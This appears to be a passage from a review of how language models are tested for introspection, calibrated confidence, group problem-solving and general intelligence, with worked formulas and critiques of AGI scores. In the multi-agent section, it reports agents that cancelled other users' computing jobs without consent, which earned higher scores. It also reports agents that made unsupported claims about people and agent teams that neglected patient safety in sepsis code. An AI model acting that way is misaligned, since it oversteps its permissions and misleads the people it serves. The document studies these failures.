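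Results vary with the model and the kind of state. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested six models from two families and found that introspection was reliable in models with at least about 2 to 3 billion parameters, but no better than chance in models with 1 billion. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state representing pain into models. The state changed their behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it at the point where the answer formed. They could also train a model to name it without error. Without that training, the models reported the state more often than in matched control conditions in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. A model's failure to mention a state is therefore poor evidence that the state is absent.

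The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether language models have privileged access to their own internal states. One experiment it covers compared models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, with the probabilities they assigned to the sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

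### Confidence that tracks correctness

Confidence is the easiest kind of self-report to check, since a program can compare it with an answer key. If a model gets 60% of questions right and gives 60% confidence on every one, its average confidence matches its accuracy, but the ratings don't show which answers are wrong. Type-2 AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones ("Type-2" refers to judgements about one's own answers). It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer received higher confidence, with ties counted as half.

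Suppose a model gives three right answers, with 90%, 80% and 60% confidence, and two wrong ones, with 80% and 50%. That makes six pairs. The answer with 90% beats both wrong ones, the right answer with 80% ties with one and beats the other, and the answer with 60% loses to one and beats the other. So

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{2 + 1.5 + 1}{6} = 0.75$$

A model that always states the same confidence ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Always claiming ignorance would also score 0.5, although that strategy works on the knowledge-boundary test.

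In *CogBattery*, Hou and colleagues had 54 open-weight models answer two-choice questions and rate their confidence. The models' average AUROC was 0.573, compared with 0.714 for people, and 47 of the 54 fell below the human average. The models were also less accurate than people on average (66% against 72%) but more confident (86% against 79%). The AUROC gap was much smaller for the nine larger models, at 0.026, with an uncertainty range that includes zero.

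A model's confidence can be measured from the probabilities it gives "A" and "B" before answering, as well as from the confidence it states. The probability of A might be 0.95 on one question and 0.55 on another. Hou and colleagues reran 51 of the models and measured confidence by the probability of the chosen answer. In the 41 models for which they could read both probabilities on at least half the questions, AUROC was 0.763, compared with 0.569 for the same models' stated confidence on the same questions. The researchers chose the cut-off of one half after seeing the data. With 48 models, AUROC was 0.705, about the same as for people.

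The models therefore have information about which answers are likely to be wrong, but their stated confidence conveys little of it. Whether this counts as self-awareness depends on the definition. A model assigns a probability to "A" as part of producing its answer, which need not involve any judgement about itself. Even an accurate report of confidence wouldn't settle the matter. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a model in which the mechanism for recognising whether it knows of a person or thing seems to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve the facts. Such a model could answer questions about its knowledge correctly without examining its own internal states.

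### Bets that followed the label

Turn Bench proposed betting for DeepMind's contest because it seems to avoid the problem of unreliable statements. In *CogBattery*'s betting test, the model decides which of two artificial grammars produced a string of letters, then bets one or two sweets on its answer. A model that recognises when it is guessing should bet less on those answers.

Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same bet (29 low and eight high). Gemma3 27B classified 86.7% of the strings correctly but bet low every time. This could reflect extreme caution or a complete lack of insight into its own accuracy.

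The rerun suggests that many models were choosing a letter rather than an amount. Hou and colleagues labelled the two bets A and B, and ran the test once with A as the low bet and once with A as the high bet. A cautious model should switch letters when the labels swap, while a model that prefers one letter should keep choosing it. Of the 51 models, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time across both versions, and only seven consistently chose by amount. Those 30 included 21 of the 36 retested models that had originally always placed the same bet.

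So for most of these models, the constant bets probably had little to do with confidence. The evidence is indirect, because the original test used the numbers 1 and 2 rather than letters, and it leaves 15 of the 36 unexplained. But the original test could not have revealed the problem, because each number always meant the same bet. Han and colleagues found a similar preference for answer letters in their A-not-B questions. Any test that infers a mental state from a choice between two labels should swap the labels.

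The bet can also be badly designed. If a right answer wins the stake and a wrong one loses it, a player with a better than even chance on every question does best by always betting high, however well it can tell its stronger answers from its weaker ones. Turn Bench's proposed bet is better in this respect because it penalises wrong answers more heavily.

### Fifteen items from a plane crash

For social problem-solving, Momentè and colleagues set aside *Large Language Models for Collective Problem-Solving* (Du, Rajivan and Gonzalez, 2024), which compared groups of two to four GPT-4 agents with 28 human groups on the Winter Survival Task. In this task, a group that has survived a plane crash in the cold must rank 15 salvaged items, such as a compass and a bar of chocolate, by their importance for survival. Each member ranks the items alone before the group discusses them and agrees on a ranking.

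A program scores the result by comparing it with an expert's ranking:

$$\text{score} = 100 - \sum_{i=1}^{15} |\text{group's rank}_i - \text{expert's rank}_i|$$

If the expert ranks an item first and the group ranks it fourth, the group loses three points. A random ranking loses about 75 points on average and so scores about 25, although the paper gives 15.

The study used human judgement in three places. An expert supplied the ranking, people formed the comparison groups, and people labelled remarks in the human conversations by type (proposal, agreement, disagreement or confirmation) and tone (positive or negative). Du and colleagues trained programs on 60% of these labels and used them to label the agents' conversations. On the remaining human conversations, the programs matched people's labels 72.4% of the time for type and 81.3% for tone. Nobody has to grade a new model's groups by hand,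 so "requires human evaluation" is a poor description of this test too.

The agents' groups scored higher than the human groups and used far fewer words. The higher scores may come from GPT-4's training data, since the expert's ranking is publicly available online. A better measure of the group's work is how much the discussion improved on the members' own rankings. Du and colleagues report significantly greater improvement for agents than for humans in groups of two and four, using a lenient significance threshold of 10%. But the test statistic they give for groups of four corresponds to a p-value of about 0.17, which is not significant even at 10%.

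The term "social problem-solving" is also ambiguous. It can mean solving a problem as a group, such as ranking survival gear, or resolving a problem between people, such as a quarrel between flatmates. A good score on the first kind is weak evidence of ability on the second, and an expert can't write a single correct solution to the flatmates' quarrel.

### Scoring a team by its results

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) shows why agreement is a bad measure of a group's success, even though a program can detect it without knowing the right answer. Shao used another of Peter Wason's puzzles, in which four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the players decide which ones to turn over to test a rule. Each agent received the initial answer of one member of a real human group, and the agents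 then discussed the puzzle. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85% of the agent groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 74% of all the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer.

A better outcome score measures whether the group's work succeeds. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a project manager divided it among eight coders. They then ran the finished program on 100 new patient records, 28 of them from patients with sepsis. The safety score is the share of those 28 patients that the program would treat, so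 nobody has to judge the code or the conversation.

The agents had two goals that they could not both meet: catching at least 95% of the sepsis cases and spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating 27 sepsis patients and discharging everyone else would still cost $1,445 per patient on average. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams scored 59 percentage points lower on safety than a single agent. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

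*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different people. In one of its four settings, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. A case counts as a success only if the patient gets an appointment in time and the person displaced gets a new one. When the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls, a single GPT-5.6-sol agent handling every caller succeeded in 92.6% of cases, while a team with one agent per caller succeeded in 56.9%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the figures were 96.8% and 92.8%.

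The single-agent control shows that the model can do the clinic's work, so the team's lower score must come from dividing the work between agents. The comparison between scattered and complete facts suggests that GPT-5.6-sol's teams mainly had trouble putting information together. Claude Opus 5's teams did about equally badly in both cases (70.2% and 71.1%), so their problem was different. They often had the necessary facts but booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

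Some group tasks have no such measure of success. Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, and had to use a model to grade the proposals.

### How the group got there

Two teams can reach similar results in different ways. Srinivasan and colleagues tried two ways of improving the sepsis teams. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system raised the safety score by about 26 points, and having the manager write a safety document for everyone raised it by about 15. To find out why, they had a model read every transcript and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 76% of the gain from making one coder responsible but only 6% of the gain from the document. The document seems to have made the agents more cautious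 about their own parts without making anyone check the whole program.

The same three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. That share may be too high, because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's final results beforehand. It had to support its labels with quotations, but it could still have searched more thoroughly for neglect where the results were bad.

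A total can also hide who pays for it. In another setting, Paliskara and colleagues had agents for 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs, and scored the value of the completed work. They separately measured how evenly it was spread among users with the Jain index, which for $n$ users who achieve shares $x_i$ of their goals is

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum x_i\right)^2}{n \sum x_i^2}$$

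The index is 1 if all four users achieve half of their goals, but 0.5 if two achieve all of theirs and two achieve none, although the average is the same. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a similar problem in a route-choice experiment. Mixed groups of people and agents had lower total costs than agent-only groups, but when agents were in the majority, they had higher costs than the people.

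An outcome score can even reward bad conduct. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent, 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Within the same scenario, runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so a laboratory that selected models by total score would tend to favour agents that interfere with other users' jobs.

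In a third setting, agents arranged shared meals and trips and were scored on whether the final order or booking respected one user's request. Opus 5 agents made unsupported claims about people in 58% of the team runs. A program could score the bookings from the logs, but a reader had to judge whether a claim was unsupported or whether a colleague had consented. Paliskara and colleagues used Claude models for both tasks and did not check the models' verdicts against human judgements.

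## What missing tests mean for claims about model capability

If nobody has tested whether a model can regulate emotions, the missing result is not evidence for or against the ability. This is easy to forget when researchers combine many results into one score, because the score doesn't show whether they left any abilities untested.

### Claims that a model has an ability

A developer who says that a chatbot can calm upset users needs results from a test of that ability. Results for related abilities can mislead. In Lv and colleagues' data, for example, nine models' ranking on questions about emotions was unrelated to how well their replies helped users regulate emotions.

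Even when a test of an ability exists, a high score may not support a claim about that ability. Hou and colleagues gave 54 models two tests that psychologists use to measure working memory. In one, the model repeats a series of digits, and in the other it checks each letter against the one two or three places earlier. Scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.076 among the models, compared with 0.317 among people in an earlier study. A developer with a high score on one test would have almost no basis for predicting the model's score on the other, let alone for a claim about its working memory in general.

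### Claims that a model matches people

Someone who says that a model matches people in general is making a claim about a whole list of abilities, so every gap in the list adds uncertainty. Suppose a list has $n$ abilities, of which $k$ have tests, and a model averages $m$ on those tests, with every score between 0 and 1. Each untested ability could also have any score from 0 to 1, so

$$\frac{km}{n} \le \text{average over the whole list} \le \frac{km + (n-k)}{n}$$

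Momentè and colleagues' list has 16 abilities, 11 of them with tests. If a model averages 90% on the eleven, its average over all sixteen lies between

$$\frac{11 \times 0.9}{16} \approx 62\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{11 \times 0.9 + 5}{16} \approx 93\%$$

The limits would still be 31 points apart if the model averaged 50% or 99% on the tested abilities. A higher average raises both limits by the same amount, so only new tests can narrow the gap.

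A score of zero on all five untested abilities is unlikely for a model that does so well on the rest. A reader who assumes at least 50% on each gets a lower limit of 77.5%. That assumption may be reasonable, but it is a guess about abilities nobody measured, and anyone who quotes the narrower range should say that it depends on this guess.

The uncertainty also depends on how researchers combine the scores. A geometric mean multiplies all $n$ scores and takes the $n$th root, so a single zero makes the mean zero. If the eleven tested abilities had a geometric mean of 90%, the mean for all sixteen could be anything from 0 to 93%.

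Burnell and colleagues don't average across their ten faculties. In their view, a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. By this standard, a single bad result refutes the claim that a model matches people, and the claim can't be established until all ten faculties have been tested.

### Claims that a model lacks an ability

A missing test is not evidence that models have an ability or that they lack it. A failed test is better evidence that a model lacks the ability, provided that nothing else in the test caused the failure.

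*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models on a search game that neuropsychologists use to test working memory. The player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses points for trying boxes that can't contain one. On one version of the game, GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 with pictures alone and 0.989 when text accompanied the pictures, although the text added no new information about the game. People who had a record of their earlier moves, as the models did, averaged 0.981. A researcher who had used only the pictures might have concluded that GPT-5 can't keep track of a search, although it does so as well as people when it has the text.

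Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describe a similar difference on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of finding the missing piece of a pattern. The best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a description in words instead of the image. On another set of visual puzzles, models did much worse after an engineer enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models' remaining difficulty is probably in seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them.

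Instructions can matter as much as format. In *DMAIC-Bench*, for example, GPT-6 Astra made better decisions when the instructions allowed it to stop. Before claiming that a model lacks an ability, a researcher should therefore find failures across several formats and instructions, on tests whose other demands the model can meet.

### What GPT-5's score of 57% includes

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a prominent attempt to measure general intelligence, illustrates these problems. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on many mental tests correlate. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score". GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5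 scored 57%.

The definition consists of task descriptions with examples and thresholds, not a fixed dataset, and people can grade a system by hand using the best tests available. It can therefore include abilities that have no automated benchmark, but it contains very little on inhibitory control and nothing on emotion regulation. The table shows the closest items.

| Item | Weight (%) | What the system has to do | GPT-5's score (%) |
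|---|---|---|---|
| **Closest to inhibitory control** | | | |
| Naming facility | 1 | Name pictured objects quickly, with a Stroop effect under 90 milliseconds | Not given separately |
| Adaptation | 1 | Work out an unstated card-sorting rule and drop it when it changes | 0 |
| Simple reaction time | 1 | Respond at once to a signal, such as the letter Q in a spoken series | 0 |
| Hallucinations | 4 | Avoid making up facts | 0 |
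| **Closest to emotion regulation** | | | |
| Commonsense | 2 | Answer everyday questions, including some about what makes people angry | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | Work out what other people know, believe or want | 2 |
| Auditory working memory | 2 | Remember sounds, and repeat a sentence with changes such as a sigh or a laugh | 0 |

Only the Stroop limit directly tests inhibition. The others require some inhibition but also depend on other abilities. The card-sorting test mainly measures cognitive flexibility. In the reaction-time example, the system has to stay silent between signals, but most letters are not Q, so it has no habit of responding that it must suppress. A model that declines to make up a fact may be resisting a tempting answer, or it may recognise that it doesn't know.

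The Stroop limit is also a poor test for a language model. Hendrycks and colleagues set it in milliseconds, but a model's speed depends largely on its hardware. They state no minimum accuracy, so a model that always answered with the printed word could meet the limit by taking equally long on congruent and incongruent trials, even though it got every incongruent trial wrong.

The published results don't show whether GPT-5 met the limit. Naming facility is one of six kinds of fluency, worth 1% each, and the results give only the total, which is 4% for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-4 presumably lost the other two points on naming pictured objects and on drawing, because it couldn't perceive or generate images. GPT-5 may have lost the same two points.

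No item tests whether a system can improve somebody's mood or work steadily under emotional pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues say they spread interpersonal skills over several domains. They place cognitive empathy, the understanding of other people's feelings, under commonsense. One example there is a question about whether people would get angry at someone who burned children for fun, which tests knowledge of emotions rather than the ability to regulate them.

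A system with no inhibitory control might lose very few points, and one that couldn't regulate emotions would lose none. If emotion regulation became an eleventh domain with the same weight as the others, GPT-5's score could be anywhere from 52% to 61%, and a system that now scores 100% could drop to 91%.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that a total can hide a crippling weakness. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory storage, the domain in which GPT-5 scored zero. They recommend publishing the scores for each domain alongside the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) argues that researchers must disclose their discretionary choices, which include the weights, the way they adapt human tests to machines and the rule for combining scores. The disclosure should also list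 omitted abilities, because leaving an ability out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

GPT-5's overall score depends heavily on the rule for combining domain scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets great strength in one domain offset total failure in another. Its alternative penalises uneven profiles and gives GPT-5 about 24%. But a stricter rule can only penalise measured weaknesses, so this figure also leaves out emotion regulation.

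The 57% result is old. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used scores from their table. Newer models would very probably do better, but without a published breakdown nobody can say on which items.

In October 2025, Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. Khoja and Hiscott based this forecast on estimates of how hard it would be to fix each area where GPT-5 lost points. The method suits a forecast of the score, but a forecast of when AI will match people in general would also have to consider abilities that aren't on the list, since a model can't lose points on them.

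### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) scored 150, and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) scored 161. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, the group reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

These scores track progress well, but they don't measure what percentage of human abilities a model has, and a score of 174 doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 has passed some human level at 100. The total doesn't show how well a model inhibits a response or regulates emotion. Even if Epoch AI added a benchmark for one of these abilities, a model could do badly on it and still get a high total from its other results.

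The scale also makes it impossible to calculate limits like the 62% and 93% above, which require a fixed list and a maximum score. Epoch AI's table gives a range around each model's score, such as 158 to 170 for GPT-5.5 Pro. These ranges can reflect uncertainty about the results in the index, but not about abilities its benchmarks leave out.

### The argument that general intelligence has arrived

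In September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, referring to GPT-6 Astra. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agrees with Marcus's criticism but still concludes that AGI has arrived.

The research firm had published its own definition of AGI in August 2025, describing it as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. The firm expected AGI to arrive in stages, beginning with systems that work in a specific domain under close supervision.

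Forrester's main evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games on which leading models had previously scored about 1%. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' software and 99.9% with software from OpenAI that improved its memory. Astra also wrote its own program libraries during play. Forrester considers tool-building achieved, learning barely achieved, and collaboration the weakest of the three. Learning rates so low in Forrester's assessment because Astra loses what it learned when the session ends.

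Forrester replies that people who want AI to pass further tests first are moving the goalposts from general intelligence to superintelligence. This reply has some force, because Forrester set its criteria a year in advance, whereas a critic can always name another untested ability. A long list of tests can also require more than most people can do. If 16 abilities were unrelated, only one person in 65,536 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share would be higher, but most people would still fail.

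This is a good reason not to require above-average performance on everything, but it doesn't make further tests unnecessary. Evaluators could set a level for each ability that 95% of adults reach. If the abilities were unrelated, 44% of adults would pass all 16, and more would actually pass because human abilities are correlated. Ordinary inhibitory control and emotion regulation are well short of superintelligence, and it is fair to ask anyone who says a model matches people whether the model has them.

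The missing tests don't refute Forrester's narrower claim, because a system can work competently in one domain under close supervision without matching people in every ability. They matter more to Forrester's judgement of collaboration, which depends on several socio-emotional skills. Forrester says current models can clarify goals through conversation, though unreliably, but it cites no test. Its first stage is also hard to reconcile with its definition, which requires software to work across domains.

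### Predicting untested abilities from tested ones

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is a better reason to think that gaps matter little. If untested abilities follow the same pattern, researchers can predict them from existing results, and the true range for a model that averages 90% would be much narrower than 62% to 93%.

Haznitrama and colleagues found strong support for the pattern in the results of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that could explain why scores correlate. A single dimension, or general factor, accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark correlated with this factor at more than 0.76, so it accounted for at least 58% of the variation in each one.

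How well this predicts a new test depends on how strongly the test correlates with the factor. If the correlation is $r$, the typical error of the best straight-line prediction is

$$\text{remaining standard deviation} = \text{original standard deviation} \times \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

If scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.8, predicting one from the other leaves errors with a standard deviation $\sqrt{1 - 0.64} = 0.6$ times that of the scores being predicted. Suppose models' scores on a new test of inhibitory control have a standard deviation of 15 points. Guessing the average score for every model would be within about 29 points of the truth for 95% of models. Predicting from a test that has a correlation of 0.8 with the new one would reduce that to about 18 points. That is useful for a rough expectation, but too imprecise to show that a particular model is safe to deploy or better than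 a close competitor.

Haznitrama and colleagues also measured such a correlation directly, using their benchmark NeuroCognition, which consists of the box-search game, Raven's matrices and the card-sorting test. Across ten models, the average NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, which leaves 51% of the standard deviation unpredicted. The correlation favours the general factor, because the three tests look unlike most benchmarks. But with only ten models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, so the unpredicted part could be from 26% to 86%.

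An average can also be easier to predict than its parts. Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices had almost no correlation with the benchmark average (0.09), so predicting them from general capability would have been hardly better than guessing the mean. None of the three tests measures emotion regulation. The card-sorting test comes closest to measuring inhibitory control, since it records how often a model returns to a rule that has already failed, but it was designed to measure flexibility.

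The general factor therefore can't replace a missing test. To predict emotion regulation from other results, researchers need to know how strongly the two correlate, which requires testing emotion regulation in a good number of models. After that, they could use the factor to estimate emotion regulation in new models without testing each one.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that models match people. If every model scored 30 points lower on emotion regulation than on other abilities, the models' order and the correlation would stay the same. Patel and colleagues found something like this with long lists of conflicting colour words, where several leading models of 2025 failed badly despite excellent results elsewhere.

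Correlations also shrink when the models being compared are similar in capability. The 156 models ranged from weak to very strong. If a new test correlated at 0.8 with general capability across that range, the correlation would fall to about 0.55 in a group with half the spread. The general factor is therefore least useful to buyers when they choose among a few leading models, as they usually do.

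Human test results are not a safe guide to these correlations either. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that reasoning tests predict people's performance on many other tasks but may not do so for AI, and they cite this as a reason for giving their ten domains equal weight. Haznitrama and colleagues compared which versions of their tests were hard for people and for models. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people about as closely as people resembled one another. The other eight models showed no resemblance or tended to do relatively better on the versions where people did worse.

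### Whether the names fit the models

The main dimension in Hou and colleagues' 13 psychological tests accounted for 39% of the variation in scores, compared with 75% for Haznitrama and colleagues' ten standard benchmarks. The two studies used different models and slightly different methods, but the gap suggests that general capability predicts scores on laboratory tests less well than scores on standard benchmarks. Most of the variation in Hou and colleagues' scores must then come from something else, and the natural candidate is the specific abilities the tests are supposed to measure.

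They checked this by sorting the tests into five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory (remembering particular events or lists), social reasoning and metacognition. The cognitive control group contained the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tests. If the group names describe real divisions in models, a model's flanker and go/no-go scores should help predict its Stroop score beyond what its general capability predicts.

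The study set aside one family of models at a time, such as all the Llama models, and used the other families to learn to predict each test score from the main dimension of the other twelve tests. Adding the model's average score on the other tests in the same group reduced the prediction error by 3.02%, with an interval from −5.85% to 6.01%, so the added average could make no difference or make predictions slightly worse.

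Hou and colleagues tried all 600,600 ways to divide the 13 tests into groups of the same sizes as the psychological ones. About 88,000 of these groupings (14.62%) predicted scores at least as well as the psychological grouping. Grouping the tests by the kind of response they require, such as recalling a series or choosing a label, reduced prediction error by 4.63%, but this gain was not reliable either.

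A negative result might mean only that the method can't detect groups that exist. Hou and colleagues therefore simulated 100 sets of scores with groups about as distinct as those they had estimated in people. In 97 of them, at most 5% of arbitrary groupings did as well as the correct one. The comparison with arbitrary groupings can detect groups that distinct, so the observed 14.62% is evidence against such groups in the models. The error reduction is much weaker evidence, because its interval excluded zero in only 26 of the 100 simulations.

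Hou and colleagues added the simulation after seeing the main results, and they note that finding no reliable advantage for the psychological groups doesn't make them equivalent to arbitrary ones. The analysis covers only these 13 text versions and can't show that models lack the abilities. It also doesn't establish that models differ from people in this respect. In five of the tests, same-group correlations exceeded the others by 0.158 on average in people and fell short by 0.022 in models, but the interval for the difference between people and models included zero.

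One explanation for the result is that psychologists' categories of human ability don't fit model behaviour. People's abilities depend on a brain with limited memory and attention, while a language model acquires its abilities by training on text and may combine them differently. The digit and letter tests support this view, because models' scores on each test were highly consistent but scores on the two tests barely correlated with each other. The repeated-digits test correlated much more strongly with the Stroop test (0.44) than with the letter test from its own group. In people, its correlation with the Stroop test was only 0.06.

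The other explanation is that the text versions of the tests are too poor to show the divisions. A test can give consistent results without measuring the intended ability. In the list-learning test, people hear 16 words several times and remember more of them each time. The models could still see the list, recalled 13.5 words on the first attempt and didn't improve, so the test hardly measured their memory. In the betting test, many models apparently chose a favourite label. With two or three tests per group, one or two bad ones can hide a real division.

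The second explanation is easier to defend for now because these faults are visible in the tests, but it doesn't rule out the first. To distinguish them, researchers could measure inhibitory control and working memory in several formats each, using the same formats for both. If the tests measure the abilities they are named after, a model's score on one inhibition test should predict its score on another in a different format. If scores depend on the format instead, the tests are at fault. If good tests of one ability still give inconsistent results, psychologists' categories probably don't suit these models.

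Either explanation is a reason not to name a test after a broad ability and treat its score as a measure of that whole ability. Bean and colleagues found that only about half of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity. A developer can avoid the problem by reporting the specific result, for example that a model answered 90% of incongruent Stroop trials correctly. That claim holds whether or not "inhibitory control" is a useful category for models.

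### From test scores to performance in use

A user may not care about categories if the tests predict how a model behaves at work. Burnell and colleagues see good theoretical reasons to expect that they do. A system that can't plan would probably struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding would do badly in complicated dealings with people. But they add that researchers still need to demonstrate these relationships empirically and find out how much each ability matters in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise say that their score doesn't directly predict automation or economic effects.

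Haznitrama and colleagues are more optimistic, suggesting that gains on their tests translate into gains on related real-world tasks. Their evidence is thin. They compared each test with an outside benchmark that makes similar demands, not with real-world tasks. Raven's matrices correlated at 0.87 with a set of visual puzzles, but across only six models. The box-search game correlated at 0.43 with questions about long texts, and card-sorting at 0.24 with a test of switching tasks, and neither result was statistically significant.

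Burnell and colleagues consider it essential for a company about to deploy a model to test the system on the actual workflow, whatever its cognitive scores. They see cognitive tests as a way to help explain why a system failed and what to improve. For instance, if a customer-service agent issues refunds it should have withheld, a good test of inhibitory control could help show whether the agent misunderstood the policy or gave in to an insistent customer.

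To justify that use, researchers would have to show that inhibition scores predict such failures better than general capability alone. They could give many models a set of inhibition tests, count how often each model continues a task it should abandon, and check whether the test scores and these counts are related among models of similar general capability. If the correlation were a modest 0.3, they would need about 86 models for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, and *DMAIC-Bench* covered 13. Even 86 might not be enough, because many models are closely related.
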